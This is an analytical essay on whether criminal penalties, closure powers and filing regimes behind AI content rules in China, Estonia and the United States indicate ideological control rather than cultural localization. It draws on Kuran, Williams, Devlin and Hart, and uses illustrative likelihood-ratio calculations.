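# Criminal penalties and coercion behind AI content rules: do they show ideological control?

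## What separates cultural adaptation of AI from ideological control?

Companies and governments both change how chatbots such as ChatGPT behave from one country to the next. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia, where the American company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students built around the local curriculum and ways of teaching. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Estonia's education ministry and university researchers worked with OpenAI on a school app based on ChatGPT, and the app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools.

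The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers generative AI to the public on the mainland to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues, and to keep out content that incites people to overturn the socialist system.

Most readers would call the Estonian case adaptation and the Chinese case control. An obvious reason to distinguish them is that China backs its rule with force. How well that reason supports the distinction depends first on what "adaptation" and "control" mean.

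### Two definitions that leave out coercion

Localization has long been a software term. W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, describes it in *Localization vs. Internationalization* as adapting a product to the language, cultural and other requirements of a target market. Researchers also use the term for language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), it means tailoring answers to the norms, values and context that the language of a question implies. A cultural question in Bengali should get an answer faithful to Bengali culture rather than a translated American one. Language is an imperfect proxy for culture, according to the paper. Bengali speakers, for example, live mostly in two countries with different laws. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*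 (2026) also goes beyond translation, and its requirements include the ability to represent political concepts as people in a local political culture use them. OpenAI also includes respect for local laws in localization.

Cultural localization means adapting an AI system to the language, customs, laws and expectations of its users in a particular place. Ideological control means that a state uses AI rules to make outputs support or protect an official doctrine or the rulers, regardless of what users think.

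The definitions differ in whose view sets the standard. A model that explains what Chinese readers commonly mean by "socialism" is localized. A rule that requires the model to praise socialism to all readers, whether or not they believe in it, is control. In the definition of control, "affirm" and "shield" cover different techniques. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which slants it. Shielding a ruler mostly takes censorship, while affirming a doctrine mostly takes manipulation. The definition covers only states, so it excludes an owner who bends a chatbot towards his own politics, as Ball and Hackemann report of Elon Musk and his company's chatbot Grok.

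The definition of localization includes adapting to local laws, so it can overlap with state control. If a law requires praise of the president and a company trains its chatbot to comply, the company is adapting to local law and the state is exercising control through the same product. The label "control" therefore applies to the rule and to the state that made it. A single document can contain both kinds of rule. The article of the Chinese measures that requires socialist values also requires respect for social mores and forbids ethnic discrimination. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses "local censorship" for refusals that one model makes and comparable models do not, whether the cause is cultural norms, company policy or political ideology. This definition is useful for finding differences between models, but it does not distinguish adaptation from control.

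Both definitions deliberately leave out punishment. A marker is an observable feature that people take as evidence of something harder to observe, as a doctor takes fever as evidence of infection. If the doctor defined infection as fever, no study could find out how often one occurs without the other. Likewise, if ideological control meant rules that a state enforces with prison terms and bans, coercion would mark control in every case by definition, and we would learn nothing about the world from finding them together.

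A second reason not to define ideological control by coercion comes from the theory of ideology. In *Ideology and Ideological State Apparatuses*, the French Marxist philosopher Althusser (1970) distinguished institutions that work mainly by force, such as the police, the courts and the army, from those that work mainly by ideology, such as schools, churches and the press. Schools do punish, but in his account punishment plays a secondary part in how they pass on the ruling ideas. If he was right, a state could fill its chatbots with doctrine through subsidies and officially prepared training texts while prosecuting almost no one, and a definition based on coercion would miss it.

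### The four signals

Four features of a rule are at issue as possible markers of control:

- Criminal penalties: a court can imprison or fine people for producing, spreading or requesting forbidden output.
- Withdrawal of permission to operate: an authority can suspend or close a service that breaks the rule.
- A filing regime: a company must register its model or service with the state, and usually pass a test, before offering it to the public.
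- Absence of an unlocalized alternative: people in the country cannot use any model, or version of one, that lacks the country's content restrictions.

These features do not always occur together. Prison and closure are penalties for a breach, while filing rules apply before any breach. A country can also lack alternative models without any rule against them, for instance because foreign companies see no profit in serving it. A state that does intervene can approve certain models and prohibit the rest, which Ball and Hackemann count among the main powers governments have over AI. Estonia instead brought chatbots into its schools. Shah (2026), in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials thought chatbot bans impractical and worked with both Google and OpenAI.

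### Whom a rule binds, and what a breach costs

A content rule can bind the user who types the question, the developer who trains the model, or the provider, the company that offers the model to the public. One firm is often both developer and provider. The Chinese measures bind providers, including firms that only supply a model to other companies' software. A university or company that builds a model but does not offer it to the mainland public is exempt. The measures also bind users, because the article on socialist values covers both providing and using these services. But they leave much of the policing of users to providers. A provider that discovers illegal use must act against it, for instance by warning the user or by restricting or ending the service, and must report the matter to the authorities.

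A law aimed at users punishes particular people for particular acts and leaves everyone else's chatbot unchanged. A threatened provider changes the product for every customer, including those who would never have broken any law. This kind of restriction is also harder for outsiders to see. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it.

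Sanctions also differ, and may be criminal, administrative or contractual. Criminal punishment normally requires a charge and a conviction in court, and it can include imprisonment. An administrative sanction comes from a government agency, which may warn a company, order it to correct a fault or suspend its service, usually without going to court first. Under a contract, the user accepts the provider's terms of use, and the provider can close the account of anyone who breaks them, though breaking them is not in itself a crime. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone may download, mentions a usage policy of this private kind.

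In practice, state coercion and private enforcement overlap. The Chinese central government's measures set out sanctions ranging from warnings and suspension to criminal responsibility, and they also require providers to sign a service agreement with every registered user. A provider that cuts off a user for illegal activity therefore acts under both the law and that agreement. Someone who looks only for prosecutions would see a private company enforcing its own terms and could miss the state's role.

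### Where a content rule enters an AI system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. A content rule can be applied while the developer sets the weights or later, in the service around the finished model.

The earliest opportunity to shape a model is the choice of training data. A model cannot reproduce information that its training text left out, unless someone supplies it in later training or in the conversation. OpenAI removed text on hazardous biology from the data for its gpt-oss models for safety reasons. Adding text can shape a model too. Ball and Hackemann mention a "mainstream values corpus" that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed for training Chinese models.

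After this first round, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on human judgments about which of several answers is better. At this stage a model learns to be polite, to decline a request for bomb-making instructions, or to favour one account of a historical event. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the model was never neutral, because the original text already carried the norms and omissions of its sources. Many people instead picture the result of further training as a removable cover over a neutral core.

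A provider can also give a model standing instructions through the system prompt, a hidden text placed before each conversation that the model treats as guidance on its role and limits. The provider can rewrite it in minutes. The changes to Grok apparently came about through its system prompt.

Finally, filters check what goes into the model or what comes out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its model R1, describes the filter around its official service. Software compares each user question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to a second model along with eleven safety standards, and that model's review determines whether the service retracts the exchange. One of the standards requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The wording names no country or doctrine, and it would apply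 equally to Estonian privacy law and Chinese rules on subversion.

Cultural adaptation uses the same entry points. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) sorts existing methods into those that train the model further on culturally informed data and those that supply cultural knowledge while the model is running. In its example, a model with unchanged weights receives a written description of local norms and adds suitable clothing to its advice on sunscreen. So where a rule enters a system doesn't by itself show whether the rule serves users or a doctrine, though it does affect how deep the rule goes and how far it spreads. The first three columns of ratings below follow Ball and Hackemann, who group instructions and filters together as run-time control. The last column is based on a distinction that Liu and colleagues draw.

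| Entry point | Computing cost | Ease of change | Depth of effect | Goes with a copy of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental | Yes |
| Later training | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent | Yes |
| Standing instructions | Negligible | Easy | Superficial | No |
| Filters | Moderate | Easy | Superficial | No |

The last column matters because some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. The download includes whatever training put into the weights, but not the instructions and filters that are part of the provider's own service. OpenAI therefore warns companies using its gpt-oss models that they may need to add safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products, and notes that it cannot take a model back after release.

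DeepSeek's R1 has both layers, restrictions in the model itself and filters around it. Naseh and colleagues found that the model declined questions on sensitive Chinese politics even when they ran it outside the company's servers, and Lin describes further filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite answers. The layers are hard to tell apart from outside. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put sensitive questions to another Chinese model, Qwen3 Max, through a cloud service. Some returned only an error message, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. Because the study used only cloud services, it could not determine how much of the restriction was in the models' weights.

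A restriction in a model's weights applies wherever the model is used, but it can be removed. Lin reports that independent groups retrained or edited R1 so that it answered the suppressed questions and kept most of its ability. Few ordinary users could do this. A developer can limit a filter to one country, but a restriction in the weights also affects users in countries whose customs and laws do not call for it. For those users, the restriction is not cultural adaptation, though the developer may simply have wanted to avoid building a second version.

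### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that when a state backs an AI content rule with prison, closure, compulsory filing or the exclusion of other models, this is evidence that the rule serves ideological control rather than adaptation to local culture. The strong version treats coercion as proof of control, while a weaker version holds only that coercion makes control more likely.

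The rival view is that all law coerces, so coercion shows only that a rule is law. Courts and police enforce the fines behind building codes and food labels, yet nobody infers an official doctrine from a rule about fire exits. Laws are also part of how countries differ, and a company that adapts its chatbot to a country adapts to its laws, including the penalties. Ball and Hackemann, who worry a good deal about state censorship, accept that societies differ on where legitimate speech ends and punishable hate speech begins.

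Althusser only partly supports the rival view. He held that every state institution works by both force and ideology, in different proportions. If force is present throughout the state, finding it behind an AI rule doesn't help distinguish cultural adaptation from ideological control. But he thought the ruling ideology was present throughout the state as well, so he is unlikely to have agreed that a law with penalties is merely a law.

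Both sides can agree on who faces prison and which services close. They disagree about whether states that impose a doctrine on AI use these penalties more often than other states do.

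## Why would punishment be evidence of control?

A state has little reason to threaten people into a view they already hold. Estonia doesn't need to threaten OpenAI with prison to have ChatGPT fitted to its curriculum, because the schools want the result and OpenAI wants the schools as customers. Threats become useful where companies or users would otherwise choose something else. A penalty therefore suggests that people want something other than what the rule requires, as one would expect under ideological control.

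Punishing dissent also gives people who disagree a reason to hide it, so outsiders can no longer treat stated support for a rule as good evidence that people agree with it. A government accused of control therefore can't answer the accusation by pointing to citizens who approve.

The claim about threats is the weaker part of this argument, because a penalty shows that somebody would break the rule, not that most people reject it. Nearly everyone disapproves of theft, but states still punish it because a few people steal and do real harm. Similarly, a company may agree that its chatbot shouldn't give out a private citizen's home address, but still skip the expensive work of preventing it if its competitors skip it too.

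### Agreement under threat

The economist Timur Kuran developed the argument about hidden dissent in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term "preference falsification" for when people publicly state a view they do not hold because they expect to suffer for stating their true one. In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh the policy they want, the rewards and punishments they expect from others, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. Because one voice rarely changes a policy, they choose mostly between avoiding punishment and keeping their self-respect. If the punishment is heavy enough, nearly everyone professes the official view.

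Kuran borrows the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan in his shop window to stay out of trouble. An observer who counted such signs would badly overestimate how popular communism was among greengrocers.

His article *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe, uses a small model to show how misleading the count can be. In the model, each of ten people will join the open opposition once it reaches a certain share of the population. One person needs no company. Two will join at 20%, the next six at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the last only at 100%. The one who needs no company makes up 10% of the population, too little to bring in anyone else, so the regime appears to have 90% support. Then an official insults one of the two people who would have joined at 20%, and she becomes willing to join at 10%. She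 joins, which makes 20% and brings in the other. That makes 30%, and others follow one at a time until 90% openly oppose the regime, although only her feelings have changed.

People inside such a society may be as poorly informed as the observer. Kuran cites a survey in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

If the local people who rate a model's answers during training fear punishment, they will mark the official answer as better, and the model will learn what people are willing to say rather than what they think. A developer trying to adapt the model honestly could follow those ratings and still build a product that repeats the official line.

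Social pressure can also cause preference falsification. Kuran applies the same analysis to the Indian caste system and to American debates about affirmative action, where much of the pressure comes from neighbours, colleagues and employers. Criminal penalties make public agreement less reliable, but people can still hide their views in a country with no speech crimes.

### Agreement that power has produced

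Some people agree sincerely because they have only ever heard one side. Kuran recognises this too, noting that when people keep their objections to themselves, others cannot learn from them, and after long enough an objection may not occur to anyone.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gives a reason to discount even this sincere agreement. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) starts from the difference between a state and a group that merely terrorises people. A state that coerces someone also claims that the person would be wrong to fight back. That claim obliges the state to justify its power to each person it coerces, and it cannot do so by pointing to the power itself. Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced that acceptance.

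A student may sincerely admire her country's founder when her schoolbooks, newspapers and chatbot all describe the founder as infallible and the state imprisons people who disagree. On Williams's principle, the state still cannot cite her admiration as a justification for its rule, because its own threats have kept every other view from her. Newey's essay on Williams, *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes the test as a hypothetical question about whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force.

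Williams thought the principle sound but saw that it was hard to apply, because it depends on what "produced by" means. Many democracies force children to attend school, and the children often come out believing in democracy. If compulsory lessons are enough to disqualify a belief, the principle discounts loyalty to almost every modern state. On a narrower reading, it would discount a belief only if people could not hear and voice objections while forming it. Williams does not define the phrase that way, but the reading fits his view of free speech, which he values in the first instance because people need to know whether their state has met the demand for justification.

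The principle also does not show why a state made a rule. It concerns which agreement a government may cite in its own defence. A government barred from citing its citizens' agreement could still have written a rule they would have chosen freely. Williams also accepted that legitimate states without liberal freedoms had existed, though he thought that few, if any, could meet the demand today.

### Can criminal law express a culture?

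The best-known argument for the rival view, that a penalty shows only that a rule is law, comes from a British debate about sex and the criminal law. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men. The judge Patrick Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that a society is a community of ideas, including ideas about how its members should live. If those ideas lose their hold, he thought, the society disintegrates, so it may defend them with the criminal law just as it defends itself against treason. Devlin saw no theoretical limit to this power, but in practice he wanted lawmakers to tolerate as much as they safely could and to punish only what ordinary people, such as jurors, found revolting rather than merely disliked.

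On this account, a prison sentence can reflect a culture. Jurors' feelings set the standard rather than the ruler's, so a speech law that passed Devlin's test would be closer to adaptation than to control.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He found no evidence that a society falls apart when its members depart from its sexual morality in private. He agreed that every society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence and dishonesty. But he argued that Devlin had moved from this to the much less plausible idea that a society is identical with whatever morality it has at the moment, so that any change in morals would count as its destruction. Hart also objected that punishment could freeze the morality of one period, and he saw little value in people conforming only out of fear when the forbidden act harmed nobody.

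Most of this debate concerns whether a majority has the right to punish. Even if Hart won that argument, Devlin's factual premise would survive, since a criminal law can reflect what most people feel even if it ought not to exist. Some states with harsh speech laws will therefore be following public opinion. Hart's point about freezing limits this inference, because a penalty shows at most what people felt when the legislature passed it, and opinion may have changed since.

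Unlike many rules on AI content, the British law punished conduct but left people free to argue about it. Devlin lectured, Hart published, campaigners lobbied, and Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967. Throughout, anyone could find out whether the public still supported the law. A rule that forbids a chatbot to question an official doctrine can suppress the argument. If it does, Devlin's test cannot be run, because jurors who are afraid to disagree cannot show whether they feel revulsion.

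### Proof of control and loss of evidence

People who infer control from punishment often conflate two conclusions. The first is that the state is imposing a doctrine, and the second is that public agreement can no longer count as evidence that it isn't. Kuran and Williams give good support to the second conclusion but much less to the first.

Suppose 95% of people in some country tell a pollster that chatbots should always speak respectfully of the constitution. The poll is strong evidence that the rule suits them if they could safely have said no. But if they could lose their jobs or their freedom for saying no, roughly 95% might have said yes whether they liked the rule or not. If the result would have been the same either way, it isn't evidence for or against control, and someone who thought control 50% likely before the poll should still think it 50% likely afterwards.

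Losing the poll removes one of the government's defences, but is not itself evidence of control. A government that calls its rule cultural would then need other evidence, such as surveys from before the law, the views of citizens living abroad, or anonymous interviews.

The decision to punish dissent may still be suspicious in itself, if an honest government would not destroy evidence in its own favour. But that depends on how often different kinds of state punish dissent, and neither Kuran's model nor Williams's principle gives those rates.

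### How far a penalty should move an estimate

The tool for this question is the likelihood ratio, which states how much more often a marker appears where the suspected thing is present than where it is absent:

likelihood ratio = share of controlling states with the marker ÷ share of other states with the marker

Multiplying the odds that seemed right before looking for the marker by the ratio gives the updated odds. Even odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio of 3 turns them into 3 to 1, or 75%.

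In an invented example, researchers sort 40 states into 20 that use AI rules to impose a doctrine and 20 that do not. They find that 18 of the controlling states criminalise some political or historical speech, as do 12 of the others, including democracies with laws against Holocaust denial. The shares are 90% and 60%, a ratio of 1.5. The researchers then try a narrower marker, prison for questioning the ruling party's doctrine, and find it in 14 of the controlling states and one of the others.

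| Marker (invented figures) | Controlling states | Other states | Likelihood ratio | Chance of control, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime to utter some political or historical speech | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Prison for questioning the ruling party's doctrine | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 14 | about 93% |

Nearly every controlling state has the broad marker, but it is still weak evidence of control because it is also common elsewhere. Someone who looks only at controlling states will see the 18 that have the marker and miss the 12 other states that also have it.

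Even a ratio of 14 is not conclusive on its own. If a state seemed only 10% likely to be practising control, the ratio would raise that estimate to about 61%. The ratio also depends on so few cases that it would drop to 7 if researchers found the narrow marker in two of the other states instead of one.

The narrow marker is better evidence of ideological control than the broad one largely because it mentions the ruling party's doctrine, and protecting an official doctrine is already part of what ideological control means. The prison sentence contributes less to the improvement than what the law protects. Measuring the prison sentence's contribution separately would require comparing states that protect a doctrine with penalties to states that protect one without them.

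Criminal penalties, closure powers, filing duties and missing alternatives also should not be counted as four separate pieces of evidence, because a state that has passed one such measure may well pass the others. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and they occurred independently, finding all four would raise a 50% estimate to about 84%. If they always came together, finding all four would raise it only to 60%, the same as finding one.

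Nobody has the real counts for AI rules, but speech crimes are common. Defamation remains a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO figure cited in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The restrictions the paper refers to include laws against insulting officials and lèse-majesté laws, which protect monarchs.

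Criminal defamation cannot have a high ratio, because 160 countries are on the list. Even if 60 of the United Nations' 193 members practised ideological control and all 60 were on the list, the other 100 listed countries would make up about 75% of the remaining 133 members. The ratio would then be only 1.3.

Active enforcement might be a better marker. The Oversight Board notes that many countries do not actively enforce these laws. When it chose countries for its own study, it counted a country as restrictive only if it found evidence of enforcement. A count of statutes doesn't distinguish unused laws from laws that send many people to prison.

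### Control with few penalties

The absence of a marker is also evidence. In the invented figures above, only six of the 20 controlling states have no law that imprisons people for questioning the party's doctrine, so finding that a state has no such law would lower a 50% estimate of control to 24%. This inference depends on the assumption that most controlling states punish openly.

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman give reasons to doubt that punishment is evidence of control. Their paper *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and book *Spin Dictators* (2022) describe rulers who stay in power mainly by persuading the public that they govern well. Such a ruler needs to keep better-informed people from contradicting this publicly, and can buy them off, put friendly owners in charge of the media, or censor quietly. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, for example,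 the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed the owners of television channels. Open violence would make the ruler less convincing, because it suggests that he has something to hide. When these rulers do go after a critic, they often prefer a charge that sounds non-political, such as tax fraud.

Guriev and Treisman compared dictators by the decade in which they took power. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, the share they classed as ruling by fear fell from 60% to under 10%, while the share ruling by spin rose from 13% to 53%. They classified whole regimes, not AI rules, and a ruler may well treat chatbots differently from newspapers. But if something similar holds for AI, the invented figure of 14 punishing states out of 20 is too high. If the figure were seven, the absence of such a law would lower a 50% estimate of control only to about 41%. The law would still be seven times as likely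 in a state that exercises control as in one that doesn't. Harsh penalties for doctrinal dissent can therefore be good evidence of control, but their absence is only weak evidence against it.

### The American rules on "woke AI"

A dispute in the United States shows that it is harder to judge whether rules amount to ideological control when they carry no criminal penalties. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" calls for accurate answers that include any uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

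The government justifies the order as a way to protect the quality of the models it buys. According to the order, ideological agendas make models less accurate, as when an image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. Seen this way, the order resembles any other buyer's specification. Vendors can sometimes satisfy its neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments instead of removing them, for instance by handing over the system prompt.

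The order's critics can point to the same text, which names one ideology as a threat, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among its concepts. Americans disagree about both, and a government that classes one side of that disagreement as distortion comes close to having a doctrine of its own. At the signing, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" and urged all American companies to reject it, which goes well beyond what agencies buy. Ball and Hackemann cite the administration's pressure on companies to drop DEI instructions to show that democracies also try to influence AI politically.

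The penalties are commercial. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. No one faces prison, no service has to close, companies don't have to register models before offering them to the public, and the public can still use any model it likes.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, followed with detailed instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for their usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, filters, tests for political bias, and any changes made to satisfy a government other than the federal one. OMB's restatement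 of the neutrality principle omits the order's words "such as DEI". The controls an agency may ask about include instructions added for a particular customer, so a company could in principle supply a federal version and leave its public product unchanged.

The rule works as a quality standard if agencies use these powers to act on complaints about slant in either direction, but as ideological control, without any of the four markers, if they act only on answers that offend the administration. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which is happening. Hickok (2026) criticises the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

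The rules are in force and still developing. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the Department of Energy issued an acquisition letter, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), in May. OMB's memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has been drafting a standard contract clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June draft dropped that qualification and requires contractors to ensure that the system follows them.

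A separate proposal would reach models that ordinary consumers use. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which Trump had requested in another executive order the previous December. The FTC's theory is that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers a chatbot towards ideological goals instead of the goals that "consumers request or reasonably expect", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) puts it. On paper, users' expectations set the standard, as they do in cultural localization.

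The FTC (2026) also treats coercion as a sign of ideological control. It argues that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act "appears to coerce companies" into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Colorado wrote the act to curb discrimination by automated systems, and its supporters could answer, as Devlin might have, that the state is enforcing a value its people share. Both sides agree that the act compels companies, so the compulsion can't be used to settle which account is right.

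Opponents have turned the same charge against the FTC. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech that the administration dislikes. Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls the FTC's premise speculative in *Chilling Political Dissent* and notes that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

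The proposal may also be narrower than these objections suggest. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) points out that it covers what companies promise about their chatbots, explicitly or by implication, and not every answer a chatbot gives. Public comments closed on 31 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*, the FTC has since neither adopted a final version nor given a date for one, and it has no test for telling a deliberately slanted answer from an honest mistake.

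## How does China enforce its AI content rules?

Unlike the FTC, China has a written test for judging a chatbot's answers. The Interim Measures of 2023 set out the content rules, but most of the penalties come from other laws. A technical standard describes the test companies face before offering a chatbot to the public.

### From the content rule to the penalty

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's measures lists the content that AI services must keep out. The list covers incitement to overturn the socialist system, separatism, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The quoted phrase refers to services that could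 shape what the public thinks or help people to organise, and it is broad enough to include most public chatbots.

Article 21 sets few penalties of its own for breaches. Regulators first apply existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws do not cover the breach, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If the breach is also a public order offence or a crime, the police and the courts take over.

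The Cybersecurity Law matters most for content. China's legislature amended it on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Mondaq's legal review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* notes that the amendment added an article on AI that supports the technology and stresses ethics and risk monitoring. The penalties for content are in an older part of the law, which requires online service operators to stop the spread of illegal information, delete it and report it. For the most serious failures, the amendment raised the maximum fine from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Regulators can also close a website or app and revoke a company's business licence.

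Three offences in the Criminal Law are relevant to AI output. Article 105 punishes subversion of state power. Inciting others to commit subversion carries up to five years in prison, or more for ringleaders and serious cases. Chinese courts apply this article to peaceful argument. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years for essays and a petition that called for democratic reform.

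Article 293 punishes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", normally with up to five years in prison. Legislators wrote it for brawls and other disorder in public places, but in 2013 China's highest court and its chief prosecutors extended it to false information online that causes serious public disorder. Article 286-1 targets companies that run online services and their managers. It carries up to three years if a provider neglects its network security duties and defies an order to correct the fault, and illegal information then spreads widely or similarly serious harm follows.

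Police can also detain someone without trial for up to ten days for spreading rumours. A news report that someone was "detained over AI content" may therefore describe either a short administrative penalty or the start of a criminal case.

The threat of prison for AI-generated political content falls mainly on the person who publishes it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an essay urging an end to one-party rule and posts it online. Prosecutors could charge him with inciting subversion, just as if he had written the essay himself. The chatbot's provider must stop such output, retrain the model and report the matter, or risk a warning, a fine or a suspension. Its managers risk prison under Article 286-1 only if they defy an order and the material spreads.

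### Lighter duties and a longer political list

The main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft of the measures in April 2023. *China’s New AI Regulations* (Zhang, 2023), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk that month, reported that the draft included a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. Neither provision is in the final text. The draft also covered AI services that were not open to the public.

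Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, attribute the changes to the public consultation, in which companies, engineers and academics could argue for their views. They find that the final version puts more weight on developing the industry than the draft did. Some prominent Chinese scholars had argued for this, including the jurist Liming Wang, who thought falling behind technologically was the greatest danger China faced. Another legal scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, goes further and describes China's approach to its AI companies as strategically lenient.

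The final text of Article 4 protects the nation's image and national interests, which the draft that Zhang quotes in ChinaTalk did not mention. Other changes loosened the rules. The final text dropped a ban on anything that "might disrupt the economic or social order", though it added social stability to what it protects, and it narrowed "fake" information to information that is both fake and harmful. The draft required AI output to "embody" the Core Socialist Values, whereas the final text requires people who provide or use AI services to "uphold" them.

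Between April and July 2023, the same officials reduced the burden on companies and gave the state's reputation more protection. If a state's penalties were a good guide to its ideological aims, the burden and the protection should have risen or fallen together. One redraft is little evidence, and removing the fine made less difference than it seems, because Article 21 still leads to the fines in the Cybersecurity Law. But the redraft shows that rules can be lenient to industry without being lenient about opinions, and the scholars who call the measures lenient mostly mean lenient to industry.

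Beijing presents the rules as a balance between growth and safety. In the measures, it lists its aims as the healthy development of AI, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and promises "tolerant and cautious" management. An official report from September 2026 calls the policy inclusive yet cautious, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026).

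Official documents also name ideology as something to protect. Zou and Zhang quote a safety framework, published in September 2024 by the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which says that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security" as well as citizens' lives and property. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC), argues that political requirements are becoming part of how developers design and run AI systems. The filing test is the best place to check that argument because it turns Article 4's general wording into numbers.

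### What the filing test measures

The first full version of the test, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from the same standards committee in February 2024. Providers who filed a service were to assess it against this document and submit a report. A national standard with nearly the same test, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

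The letters "GB/T" mark the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but in practice companies have little choice because its stated purpose is to support filing and testing. However, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard into English, finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

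The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Core Socialist Values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health |
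| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful content in medical or financial services |

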